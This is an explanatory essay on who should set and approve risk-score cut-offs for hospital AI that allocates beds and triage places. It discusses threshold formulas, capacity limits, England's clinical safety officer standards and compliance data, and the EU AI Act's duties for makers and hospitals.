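# Who should set safety thresholds for AI that allocates hospital resources

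## What a threshold decides and who might set it

Many hospitals use software that scores patients, usually by estimating how likely each one is to deteriorate, develop an infection or return after discharge. In a 2024 survey, 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals in the United States reported having such predictive models in their electronic records. The software is an allocation system when staff use its scores to help decide who gets something scarce, such as a bed, an organ or an hour of a specialist's time. Somebody has to choose the threshold, or cut-off, which is the score above which the hospital acts.

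Suppose a hospital has ten monitored beds free one evening and a hundred patients on its ordinary wards. The software gives each patient a probability of deteriorating overnight. Thirty patients score above 10%, including ten who score 35% or more and four who score above 50%. Using the same predictions, the software flags three patients for every bed if the cut-off is 10%. If the cut-off is 50%, it flags only four patients, and six beds may stand empty while others on the wards get worse.

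### Three kinds of threshold

The 10% and 50% in this example are flagging thresholds. A patient who scores above the threshold gets a flag, a referral or a higher place in the queue.

A review threshold, also called a human-in-the-loop threshold, determines which cases must go to a person instead of being handled automatically. The hospital might let the software put everyone above 60% at the head of the bed list, leave everyone below 5% where they are, and send the rest to the duty doctor. An earlier version of this idea appears in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which derived two probabilities for a physician who is unsure of a diagnosis. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower probability, treat at once above the upper one, and order a test between them. In an allocation system, the doctor's assessment of the patient replaces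 the test. There is no settled answer about who should set these thresholds. *The AI inversion model*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes a system that sends a case to a person when a risk score passes 0.55. The paper calls that number a placeholder and proposes that ethics committees set the real one for each department.

The level of risk an organisation accepts is also a threshold, but it applies to harm across all patients rather than to one patient's score. A hospital may write down how often it will tolerate a missed deterioration and how serious that deterioration may be. It compares these rules, called risk acceptability criteria, with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after its safety measures. The tolerable level depends partly on the amount of human review. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (2026) suggests, as an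 illustration, that 60–70% accuracy might be enough for draft text that a clinician always checks, and 75–85% for software that finds evidence for a clinician. The paper leaves the actual values to local clinical governance. Accepting lower accuracy because a clinician reviews the output assumes that the reviewer catches the errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, makes that less likely.

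### The basic rule

Leave the shortage of beds aside for a moment and consider one patient. Let *p* be the probability that she will deteriorate. Let *B* be the benefit of a monitored bed if she does, and *H* the harm of moving her if she would have been fine (a bad night, needless tests, perhaps an infection). On average, moving her gains *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*H*, so the move is worthwhile when

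*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*, and therefore

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If *B* is nine times *H*, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Among ten patients who each have a 10% risk, one will need the bed, and the benefit to that patient equals the combined harm to the other nine.

Pauker and Kassirer published this single-threshold rule in 1975, five years before the two-threshold version. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the equivalent formula 1/(1 + *B*/*H*).

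The rule also works in reverse. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, assumed that the probability at which a patient would opt for treatment shows how that patient weighs a false alarm against a miss. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which means treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. Anyone who sets a hospital system's threshold at 10% weighs a missed patient against a false alarm in the same way, whether or not they realise it.

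Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) apply the rule to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They assume that severe illness or death follows in 95 of every 100 missed cancers, 15 of every 100 cancers that doctors find and treat, and 5 of every 100 needless operations. *B* is then 80 and *H* is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. They also report how the model performs at other cut-offs. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

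| Cut-off | A reason to choose it | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Balances the harms and benefits above | 98% | 64% |
| 31% | Misclassifies the fewest patients | 88% | 80% |
| 41% | Equals the share of patients in the data who had cancer | 83% | 83% |
| 50% | Cancer is more likely than not | 76% | 85% |

Moving the threshold from 6% to 31% raises missed cancers from 2 in 100 to 12 in 100. The higher threshold produces the fewest errors in total, but it is the best choice only if a missed cancer and a needless operation are equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. Wynants and colleagues therefore argue that a statistician cannot determine the right threshold from the data. Someone has to judge how much harm each type of error does, and that varies from place to place. Where waiting lists are long, for instance, a false positive does more harm because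 it delays treatment for someone who needs it.

All of this assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The patients would stay in the same order, so a test of ranking would not detect the error. But a man with a 40% risk would be told it is 4%, and he would go without a biopsy.

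### When there are not enough beds

In the hospital with ten beds, thirty patients qualify for a bed under the 10% rule. If the beds go to the patients with the highest scores, the last one goes to a patient at 35%. That becomes the working threshold, though nobody weighed harm against benefit to choose it. The rule is now "the top *k* patients", where *k* is the number of free beds, so the threshold would be lower on an evening with twenty free beds.

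When ten beds go to the ten patients with the highest scores, calibration matters less to who gets a bed, because dividing every score by ten would not change the ranking. Calibration still matters to anyone deciding whether ten beds are enough.

Strictly, the ranking should use expected benefit rather than risk, since a patient may be very likely to deteriorate yet gain little from monitoring. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, describe a general result in research on targeting that the best policy is a cut-off on the predicted effect of treatment, set at the level the budget allows. In a simulation in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), allocation by expected utility achieved 18–25% more total utility than a fixed risk threshold with identical predictions, and the advantage grew as capacity shrank. A real hospital would first have to agree on what counts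 as utility.

In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) calculated one threshold from ethical weights on missed cases, false alarms and differences between groups, and another from the number of people the service could handle, then applied the stricter of the two. Capacity determined the result in over 80% of the configurations they tested, so in most of them an argument about the ethical weights would not have changed the threshold. They used benchmark datasets, not data from working hospitals, and the share must depend on how tight a capacity limit is tested.

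The number of beds is itself a decision. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) uses a hypothetical model for admission to intensive care to show how much a limit of three beds reduces the model's benefit. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered part of the loss, but with a heavier penalty for each false positive.

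Setting a threshold under a capacity limit is harder when a flag only prompts people to act. Chan and colleagues give an example with 100 people, each of whom requests a service with probability 0.1, or 0.6 after a flag. Flagging the top 40 produces 30 requests on average. If there are 40 places, ten go unused, and the best policy is to flag 60. If there are only 10 places and they go to requesters at random, people with little need take places from people with more, and the best policy is to flag 30. In their simulation, based on sepsis-warning data from eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best one achieved.

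A hospital can also let the cut-off vary with crowding. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) includes a baseline rule that discharges patients from lowest to highest risk until the expected cost of another readmission exceeds the relief from crowding. Under this rule, a fuller hospital sends home riskier patients. Anyone who approves such a rule approves a formula, which may produce a cut-off that nobody has considered when the hospital is very crowded.

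### Proposing, approving and answering

"Setting a threshold" covers three jobs. Someone proposes a number and gathers the evidence for it. Someone with the authority to refuse approves it for use. And someone answers for it by explaining the choice and bearing the consequences when a patient is harmed.

The vendor, the hospital's own engineers or a clinical team may propose the threshold. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, guidance from 2024, tells researchers to choose it before they measure a model's usefulness, after discussion with clinical experts and patient focus groups. Senior clinicians, a committee or a public body might then approve it. In England a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician, must approve the safety documents of a health IT system. A hospital may also have a risk officer, who is responsible for the organisation's overall risk and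 need not be a clinician. Top management is above both officers, directs the organisation and is accountable for its IT. The person accountable for harm could be someone else, such as the doctor who followed the score.

In practice, these jobs overlap. According to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), most hospitals have governance teams with several responsible parties. That is probably sensible for evaluating software, but several people can share responsibility for a system even though none of them approved its cut-off.

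Who sets the threshold matters because reasonable people would choose differently. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, a 2026 study in an emergency department, tested one model at three cut-offs. The researchers lowered the first a point at a time until the model missed a smaller share of infections than physicians did in every demographic group. The second was 42.3%, the probability at which half of primary care clinicians would treat. The third was a statistical optimum, the point where the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by the widest margin. A public body, a doctor and an engineer might each defend a different one.

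### Four claims to the decision

Clinicians can argue that *H* and *B* are medical quantities and that clinicians are the people who observe them. They know what a needless transfer does to a frail patient, they owe that patient a duty, and they have to act on the flag. They also know that the right cut-off depends on how the flag is used. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of neurocritical care, nearly 70% of the patients whom the model classed as at high risk of dying survived to discharge. That many false alarms might be tolerable if the flag leads to closer observation, but terrible if it led doctors to withdraw life support, a use the paper warns against. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes how some hospitals already leave the choice of threshold to the clinical team.

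One argument for having managers and risk officers set the threshold is that they control capacity. If capacity determines the threshold, they are already setting it, and it would be better for them to do so openly. Managers can also see across wards, whereas a sepsis team sees mainly its own patients and not those whose nurse has left to answer an alarm. The right threshold also depends on how scarce beds are. At the 5% threshold for a COVID-19 triage model in *Facilitating Safe Discharge Through Predicting Disease Progression in Moderate Coronavirus Disease 2019* (2022), one correct admission was worth 19 needless ones, which made sense only while beds were less scarce. And a clinician cannot accept risk on behalf of a whole organisation. The American Hospital Association describes the governance of predictive models as an emerging priority for hospital boards, citing bias, loss of accuracy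 over time, integration errors and regulatory scrutiny among the reasons.

Engineers would reply that a 10% cut-off corresponds to a 10% risk only while the model is calibrated, and that few other people in the hospital can check this. Often nobody has. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, reviewed 29 studies, of which 24 reported how well the model ranked patients in internal tests, 15 reported calibration, and 3 reported Vickers and Elkin's decision curve analysis. Even a well-calibrated model can drift as patients and practice change, so Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, call for monitoring and recalibration after deployment. A threshold that a committee approved two years ago may now flag quite different patients. Engineers can also measure the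 risk added by choosing a convenient threshold. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) points out that guidelines favour memorable figures, and that patients who fall between the memorable figure and the best one face an avoidable risk.

Patients and the public have a different kind of claim to a say in the threshold, because *H* and *B* depend on what people value. Some patients would accept 22 serious bleeds to avoid one blood clot, while others regard a bleed and a clot as equally bad. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate that, with all else equal, treatment becomes worthwhile for the first group when the risk of a second clot reaches 0.3%, and for the second group when it reaches 5.9%. Doctors' values tend to differ from patients', and Wynants and colleagues hold that patients' values matter more.

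Scarcity strengthens the claim, because giving a bed to one patient then means refusing it to another. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* examines a resolution of Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine on intensive care, under which doctors should consider the availability of beds, the patient's need, the probability of recovery and any existing limits on treatment. Need and probability of recovery can favor different patients, and no medical fact settles which should count for more. Accountability for reasonableness is an approach to rationing that requires a way to appeal and public reasons that the people affected could accept as relevant. Patients do not always get such reasons. In a 2026 study, *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, participants struggled to see why a tool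 recommended a mental health referral when the risk of postpartum depression passed 30%. One of them asked "what about those people in the middle?" while trying to work out where treatment would start.

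## England: a clinician approves the criteria and management accepts the risk

In England, a clinician approves the rules for judging a system's risks, and the hospital's managers accept whatever risk is left. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (DCB0160, 2018) sets out both duties for organisations that deploy and use health IT. A matching standard, DCB0129, covers the companies that make the systems. Both standards date from 2009, and their current versions from 2018.

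### What DCB0160 requires

Clause 3.2.1 requires the hospital to write a clinical risk management plan that includes its risk acceptability criteria, and clause 3.2.2 requires a clinical safety officer to approve the plan. Because the plan comes first, the officer approves the criteria before anyone has rated the system against them, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria to suit the result.

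The hospital then keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could hurt a patient, with the causes, safeguards and risk rating for each. The officer must approve every version of the log (clause 3.3.2) and each clinical safety case report (clause 3.5.2), which sets out the argument and evidence that the system is acceptably safe where the hospital means to use it. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, traces safety cases back to the nuclear industry and contrasts them with approaches that presume a technology is safe once it meets certain technical standards. A cut-off needs a safety case because no technical standard could establish that 35% is a safe score at which to allocate beds in one particular hospital.

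Clause 2.3 requires the officer to be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician with knowledge of risk management and a current registration with "an appropriate professional body". NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* gives the regulators of doctors and nurses as examples. *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 1* (2025), by the consultancy Safehand, points out that the clause's wording would in theory also let a doctor qualify through the British Medical Association, which cannot stop anyone from practising. NHS England has told Safehand that it means a body that can stop someone from practising, and has indicated that registration outside the UK is acceptable.

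Clause 2.2.2 requires top management to authorise the deployment and accept the residual risk. This is separate from the officer's approval of the documents. An officer could properly approve a safety case report that describes a risk as unacceptable, provided the description is accurate.

None of these clauses mentions a cut-off score. A flagging threshold appears in the documents only if someone records it as a possible cause of a hazard or as a setting that controls one. The officer approves the threshold only by approving those documents, and may never consider it if nobody records it.

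### The maker's standard and ISO 14971

DCB0129 puts similar duties on the maker. It must assess its product's risks, appoint its own clinical safety officer and give the hospital its safety case report. If the maker relies on the hospital to control a risk, for example by choosing a suitable local cut-off, it must tell the hospital. The hospital then manages that risk under DCB0160.

Many makers also follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. DCB0129 grew out of an earlier version of that standard, according to Whitton's *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2025). Shahidipour's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (2026) describes how the two now differ.

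| | DCB0129 | DCB0160 | ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who follows it | Makers of health IT for England | Organisations in England that deploy health IT | Mainly makers of medical devices, worldwide |
| Whose safety it covers | Patients | Patients | Patients, users and others |
| Clinical safety officer | Required | Required | Not required, though a suitable clinical professional must take part |
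| What the hospital sees | The maker's safety case report | Its own documents | The residual risks, in the manual or labelling |

A hospital that had only the ISO 14971 information would learn which risks the maker thought remained, but it would have no right to see the reasoning. Nor would it know that a named clinician had approved that reasoning. (The European Union's AI Act likewise leaves the maker to judge whether the risk is acceptable.)

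The English rules also have a gap. Shahidipour explains that the DCB standards cover medical-device software that forms part of a health IT system, but not standalone medical-device software, even when the NHS deploys it. A bed-priority tool inside the electronic record would therefore need a clinical safety officer, while the same tool with the same cut-off would not if it were sold as a standalone medical device, and there is no obvious safety reason for the difference.

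### A hypothetical: the ten-bed hospital

In this example, the same imaginary hospital with ten free monitored beds follows a real NHS procedure. The *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) from Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust (TEWV) is detailed and public. TEWV provides mental health and learning disability services, so the bed tool and all the ratings below are invented.

Staff first decide whether the tool needs a safety case. Under TEWV's questions, a product needs one if it influences how patients access services, as an allocation system always does. The officer then asks the maker for its hazard log and safety case report. Suppose these show that the model was well calibrated in the maker's test hospitals, and that the maker leaves the cut-off to the buyer.

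The next step is the plan, which includes the acceptability criteria. TEWV accepts a hazard if its residual risk is low or moderate. If the risk is significant, the trust needs evidence that it has reduced the risk to as low as reasonably practicable. It accepts a high or very high risk only in exceptional cases, when an analysis shows that the clinical benefits justify it.

The officer then runs a workshop where the maker demonstrates the tool, and clinicians, IT staff, patients and carers work through "what if" questions. The project team proposes a cut-off of 35%, because that fills the ten beds. A nurse asks what will happen to the twenty patients who score between 10% and 35%. If their average risk is 20%, about four of them will deteriorate overnight on an ordinary ward. A carer asks about patients whose scores are low only because nobody has recorded their observations since lunchtime.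 The group logs both hazards and rates the first as high.

As safeguards, the hospital will have nurses check the twenty patients every hour and let the duty doctor move anyone to a monitored bed whatever the score. The group now rates the residual risk as significant, so the hospital has to show that it could not reasonably do more. Lowering the cut-off to 10% would flag all thirty patients but add no beds. Opening two more beds would help, but that takes nurses and money. The officer can estimate how much harm two beds would prevent, but only management can decide whether to pay for them. What is "reasonably practicable" therefore depends on capacity, which managers control, as well as on clinical judgement.

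Criteria of this kind also cannot identify the best of several tolerable thresholds, though they can rule out a dangerous one. TEWV has five levels of risk, and cut-offs of 30%, 35% and 40% might all be rated significant. The hospital could use the basic rule to choose among them, but it could satisfy TEWV's criteria without doing so. Whoever configures the software would then choose the threshold.

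When the safeguards are in place, the officer writes the safety case report and recommends whether to go live. If the risk is unacceptable and the benefits do not justify it, the officer recommends against deployment without further safeguards, but management makes the decision. TEWV forbids giving the officer delivery targets that could conflict with this advice. This is a sensible protection because management also appoints the officer.

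The roles are less separate at TEWV than DCB0160 might suggest. The safety officer both writes and approves the hazard log and the safety case report. The chief clinical information officer sits on the clinical risk management team, reviews the hazard log, approves both documents with the safety officer, and is one of two people who act as top management. So one of the people accepting the risk has helped to assess it. As a further check, one committee must approve every safety case report and hazard log, and another must ratify them.

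Suppose the tool goes live and the hospital has to close two of its ten beds in winter. The last bed now goes to a patient scoring perhaps 40%, although nobody has changed a setting. TEWV reviews a safety case after significant changes in use and updates it at least once a year, but staff may not see a bed shortage as a change to the software. A careful officer would write a range of working cut-offs into the safety case and require a new assessment whenever the actual cut-off fell outside that range.

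Under TEWV's procedure, top management is accountable if one of the patients passed over dies. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* says the same of the standards generally, and adds that people often wrongly believe the officer is personally accountable. The officer's professional registration is still at stake, though, and a clinician whose name is on every document could be blamed for a risk that managers accepted.

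### How far the standards bind a hospital

NHS England publishes both standards under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The section used to require health bodies only to "have regard to" a standard. NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards* explains that a provider did not have to comply if it could justify not doing so. On 7 July 2025, section 95 of the Health and Care Act 2022 came into force and replaced that duty with a duty to comply. Another amendment, in force since 5 February 2026, allows standards to bind IT suppliers too.

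DCB0160 is not yet binding. The supporting information for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that health and care bodies must continue to "have regard to" the current versions of both standards. The amended section of the 2012 Act, in the part headed *Health and adult social care services*, now requires anyone to whom a standard applies to comply with it unless they have a waiver, and future versions of the two standards are likely to use these stronger powers. BIVDA's *NHS* (2025), a trade association's notice to its members, also says that the weaker duty applies to older standards until the authorities revoke them or republish them under the new law.

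A hospital today must therefore take DCB0160 into account and needs a good reason to depart from it. Some publications describe a stricter, absolute legal requirement. Even NHS England's own *Review of digital clinical safety standards* states that compliance "is required" under the 2012 Act. NHS England also states that NHS bodies must comply with mandatory information standards as a condition of their provider licence, which lends the stricter wording some support. But its statement about the current versions of these two standards is more specific, and probably the safer guide.

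A binding version could be enforced under the 2022 Act against a private hospital but not an NHS hospital, because the Act's enforcement provisions do not apply to public bodies. The Act lets the Secretary of State demand documents to check compliance, but the licence would be the main means of making NHS hospitals comply.

### How often hospitals follow the rules

No central body monitors compliance. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests in early 2025 to 239 NHS organisations, asking what they had deployed and which safety cases they held. The organisations were trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and integrated care boards, which plan and fund care for an area. Of these, 204 replied and 178 gave totals, which added up to 14,747 technologies in use. (The publisher's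 press release for a later paper gives 14,848.) The figure counts deployments, so a product used at five trusts counts five times. This is the right way to count for DCB0160, because it requires each trust to do its own assessment.

About 17% of the technologies had safety cases under both standards, and 70% had no documented assurance under either. These percentages cover only the 8,500 to 9,300 deployments for which organisations answered the relevant questions, so the paper's figure of more than 10,000 unassured technologies is an extrapolation. The median organisation had fully assured 26% of its technologies. The overall share is lower because organisations with more technologies tended to assure a smaller proportion of them. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, the largest with 50 technologies, so it was possible at least on a moderate scale.

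Actual compliance may be lower than the survey found. Some trusts reported only three systems and others over a thousand, and one counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). A trust that leaves systems out of the count will usually look more compliant than it is. The survey also measured only whether a document existed, and some safety cases are little more than a filled-in template. However, two of the survey's four authors sell clinical safety services and so have an interest in alarming results, although the counts came from the NHS organisations themselves.

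Missing paperwork does not prove that patients came to harm. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that the risk is probably lower for systems that have run for years without trouble. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with examples of faults that went unnoticed for years. Their example closest to an allocation system is QRISK2, a calculator of cardiovascular risk. From 2009 to 2016, coding errors in one version produced wrong risk scores, affecting between 260,000 and 270,000 people, and even a perfectly chosen cut-off would not have made up for those errors.

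The study did not separate systems that score patients from other health technology, so compliance among the scoring systems could be better or worse than average. But if they are typical, most lack the clinician's approval that the English arrangement relies on.

In August 2026 some of the same researchers published a follow-up, *Unfit for the future?*, on why compliance was so low. According to BMJ Group, among the 163 organisations that supplied their safety officers' hours, trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalents and integrated care boards 0.4. These figures may be too high, because comments from the organisations suggested that officers usually did the work on top of another job. The earlier study found an average of 107 technologies in each provider trust, which would leave one full-time officer responsible for roughly 80. Oskrochi and colleagues put the officers' training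 at 9 to 12 hours, much of it online.

The follow-up identifies four causes of non-compliance:

- Staff understand the standards poorly.
- Governance and oversight are immature. Some organisations could not answer the original request because they had no central register of their systems.
- The processes for checking systems do not work well.
- Organisations treat the officer's role as an extra duty and not as a profession.

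These causes reinforce one another. An officer with only a few spare hours a week is unlikely to build a register, and without one cannot know which systems lack a safety case. Eleven organisations had made the role part of a senior leader's job, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. These leaders are senior enough to refuse a bad threshold but have little time to find it. The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, to enforce the standards.

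### Whether the officer should stay

NHS England consulted on revising both standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It had already held 11 focus groups, all of which supported keeping mandatory requirements and identified gaps in the standards, including the governance of AI. In the consultation questionnaire, NHS England asked whether the requirement for a clinical safety officer should remain. It also asked whether experienced people who are not registered health or care professionals should be able to take the role, either after extra safety training or under a registered professional's supervision.

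Safehand argues that the officer should be a registered clinician because a regulator can end the career of a clinician who signs off an unsafe system, which gives that person a strong reason to be careful. A manager or software engineer usually answers only to an employer, which may be the organisation that wants the system running soon. Clinical experience also matters. Oskrochi and colleagues write that good officers understand how technology fits into patient care and have the confidence to challenge senior decision-makers. For a bed-priority tool, that means knowing what a night on an ordinary ward is like for a patient just below the cut-off. Safehand provides clinical safety services, so it is not neutral, but the argument does not depend on trusting Safehand.

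The two main arguments for opening the role concern the supply of officers and their competence. In Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, Ben Jeeves, who chairs the Digital Health CSO Council, warned that the gap in safety assurance would persist unless the number of officers and supporting staff grew with the technology. As for competence, registration as a nurse does not show that someone can tell whether a model is calibrated, and a couple of days' training will not change that. Whitton, who also writes for a consultancy, reports that officers interpret the job very differently, and that some put great effort into low-risk products while high-risk systems get a cursory check.

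The compliance figures do not show whether a clinician should hold the role. The follow-up attributes poor compliance to lack of time, understanding and oversight, and an engineer who had to cover 80 systems would face the same problems as a doctor. The two studies also do not compare clinicians with anyone else in the role, or examine whether an officer's approval leads to better thresholds.

NHS Scotland's *Roles & Responsibilities* avoids choosing between the two professions by assigning both a lead clinical safety officer and a lead clinical safety engineer to each safety case. The English consultation raised a similar possibility when it asked about a defined supporting role for the officer. For setting thresholds, having both looks better than replacing the clinician, since the engineer can check calibration and the clinician can weigh the harms.

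Other proposals concern management. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 3* (2025) recommends that a named member of top management oversee the safety process and sign all the safety documents alongside the officer. Whitton wants much the same, arguing that officers too often carry the burden without visible support from senior leaders. Safehand says trusts with a named and active executive do much better than those where top management is a committee. It bases this on its own clients and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because a committee can accept a risk without any member feeling responsible for it.

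None of NHS England's 41 questions was specifically about who should set the acceptability criteria or approve a cut-off, although respondents could raise either in the open questions. One was about how far patients and the public should be informed about or engaged in how these technologies are kept safe. NHS England has promised a report on the responses, with its proposed approach to revising the standards. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the report, and the 2018 standards remain in force.

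## The European Union: the maker judges the risk and the hospital names the overseer

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, leaves the judgement about risk to the company that makes the software (the "provider"), whereas England divides the decision between a clinician and management. Under the Act, the hospital (the "deployer") names the people who oversee the software in use. These duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and none applies before December 2027.

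### Which hospital tools are high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, gives two routes into the high-risk class. One covers AI that is a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing's rule of thumb that devices in Class IIa and above are high-risk, while simple Class I devices, which makers certify themselves, are not. A score that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate would probably qualify by this route, since EU device law covers software intended to predict disease.

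The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. Point 5 of the list, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment. Software that shares out limited hours of home care among the people entitled to it is also high-risk. Software that schedules appointments or estimates healing time for room and bed management falls outside the emergency triage category. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published the draft on 19 May. It took comments until 23 July and does not appear to have adopted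 a final version.

The bed-management example is hard to classify because staff can use the same forecast in different ways. A forecast that a patient will be well enough to leave on Thursday helps a manager plan, but if staff start using it to decide who must leave to make room, they are using it to allocate beds. The classification, however, depends largely on the intended purpose, which the maker defines. A hospital that gives the software a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider under Article 25 and take on all the maker's duties, perhaps without its bed managers realising.

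Article 6 also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission's example is a tool that shows rescuers the location and body temperature of casualties without ranking them. A triage score could hardly qualify, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and EU data protection law counts automated predictions about a person's health as profiling. Having a nurse confirm each result would not exempt the system either, because the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a duty that comes with high-risk status, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

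### What the maker decides

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the software. The maker must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design where technically feasible, add controls for the rest, and tell the hospital what it needs to know. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

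That wording does not specify who judges or by what standard. In practice the provider judges, because it has to make the system comply. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the phrase using established principles such as "as low as reasonably practicable", the test that TEWV applies to significant risks. The Act does not adopt that test. Any clinician who takes part under ISO 14971 advises the maker and does not answer to the hospital.

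Article 9 requires the maker to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. These thresholds are most naturally read as pass marks for the test, such as catching at least 80% of patients who deteriorate. As with TEWV's risk levels, several cut-offs could meet such a mark.

Under Article 14, the maker also designs the human oversight, either by building measures into the software or by identifying measures for the hospital to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override a result and stop the system. A maker could therefore set the review threshold as well as the flagging threshold, by specifying which scores go to a doctor. The same article generally requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it requires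 no comparable check for triage.

### What the hospital decides

Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It does not name a profession, so an emergency physician could qualify, and perhaps an operations manager with suitable training. The hospital must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If normal use appears to present a serious enough risk, the hospital must suspend the system and alert the maker and the authorities. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative.

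Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Recital 96 gives healthcare as an example of such services. The hospital must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they risk, who will oversee it and how people can complain, then notify the authority of the results. This is the nearest the Act comes to making a hospital examine a cut-off, because an honest account of who is at risk would have to include the patients just below it. But the Act does not list the cut-off among the things the assessment must cover, and in similar cases the hospital may rely on an assessment that the maker has already done.

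The assessment also covers only Annex III systems, so two triage tools that do nearly the same job could bring different duties.

| | Medical device that needs outside assessment | Triage tool covered only by Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the maker's work before sale | An outside assessor, called a notified body | The maker |
| Hospital must assign overseers | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital must assess effects on fundamental rights | No | Yes, if it is a public body or provides public services |
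| Hospital must tell patients about the system under Article 26 | No | Yes, if the tool helps make decisions about them |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

A tool may be both a medical device and an Annex III system. The 2026 amendments require such a tool to go through the medical device assessment, but do not specify whether the hospital must also meet the Annex III duties. The Commission's draft examples add to the doubt because they describe emergency department tools under Annex III as making no clinical assessment. On one reading, a hospital would have fewer duties towards patients when the software does more clinical work, which is hard to justify.

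None of these articles requires a clinician to approve a threshold, at the company or at the hospital.

### A hypothetical: one triage tool

Suppose a company sells software that uses vital signs to estimate each emergency patient's chance of needing intensive care within a day. Patients who score above 20% go to the front of the queue. In the maker's tests, 50 of every 1,000 arrivals needed intensive care. At the 20% cut-off, the software flagged 100 people, including 40 of those 50. At 10%, it would have flagged 150, including 47. The lower cut-off would have caught seven more patients who needed intensive care, but with 43 more false alarms.

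The maker chooses a threshold of 20% because its test hospitals could see about 100 flagged patients promptly. Under the basic rule, that threshold treats a missed patient as four times as bad as a false alarm. The maker records the ten missed patients as a residual risk and judges it acceptable, because a doctor in those hospitals would see them within half an hour anyway. It writes the 20% threshold into the instructions. The software is a medical device, so a notified body examines and certifies the maker's work.

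A hospital where unflagged patients wait four hours then buys the software. A miss does more harm there, and a cut-off of 10% might be better. The default could still escape examination at each of these points:

- When the hospital buys the software, it must follow the instructions, but it need not ask why they specify 20%.
- The hospital assigns oversight to an experienced triage nurse, who can move any patient up the queue. She sees a flag or no flag, so a patient at 15% looks the same to her as one at 1%. She can override a result, but the Act does not give her authority over the setting.
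- The hospital monitors the software on the basis of the maker's instructions. If these ask only for false alarms and technical faults, nobody may count the patients who went to intensive care from the back of the queue.
- If the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the hospital has no duty to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

Everyone in this example could comply with the Act without deciding whether the cut-off, a reasonable choice for the test hospitals, suited this hospital.

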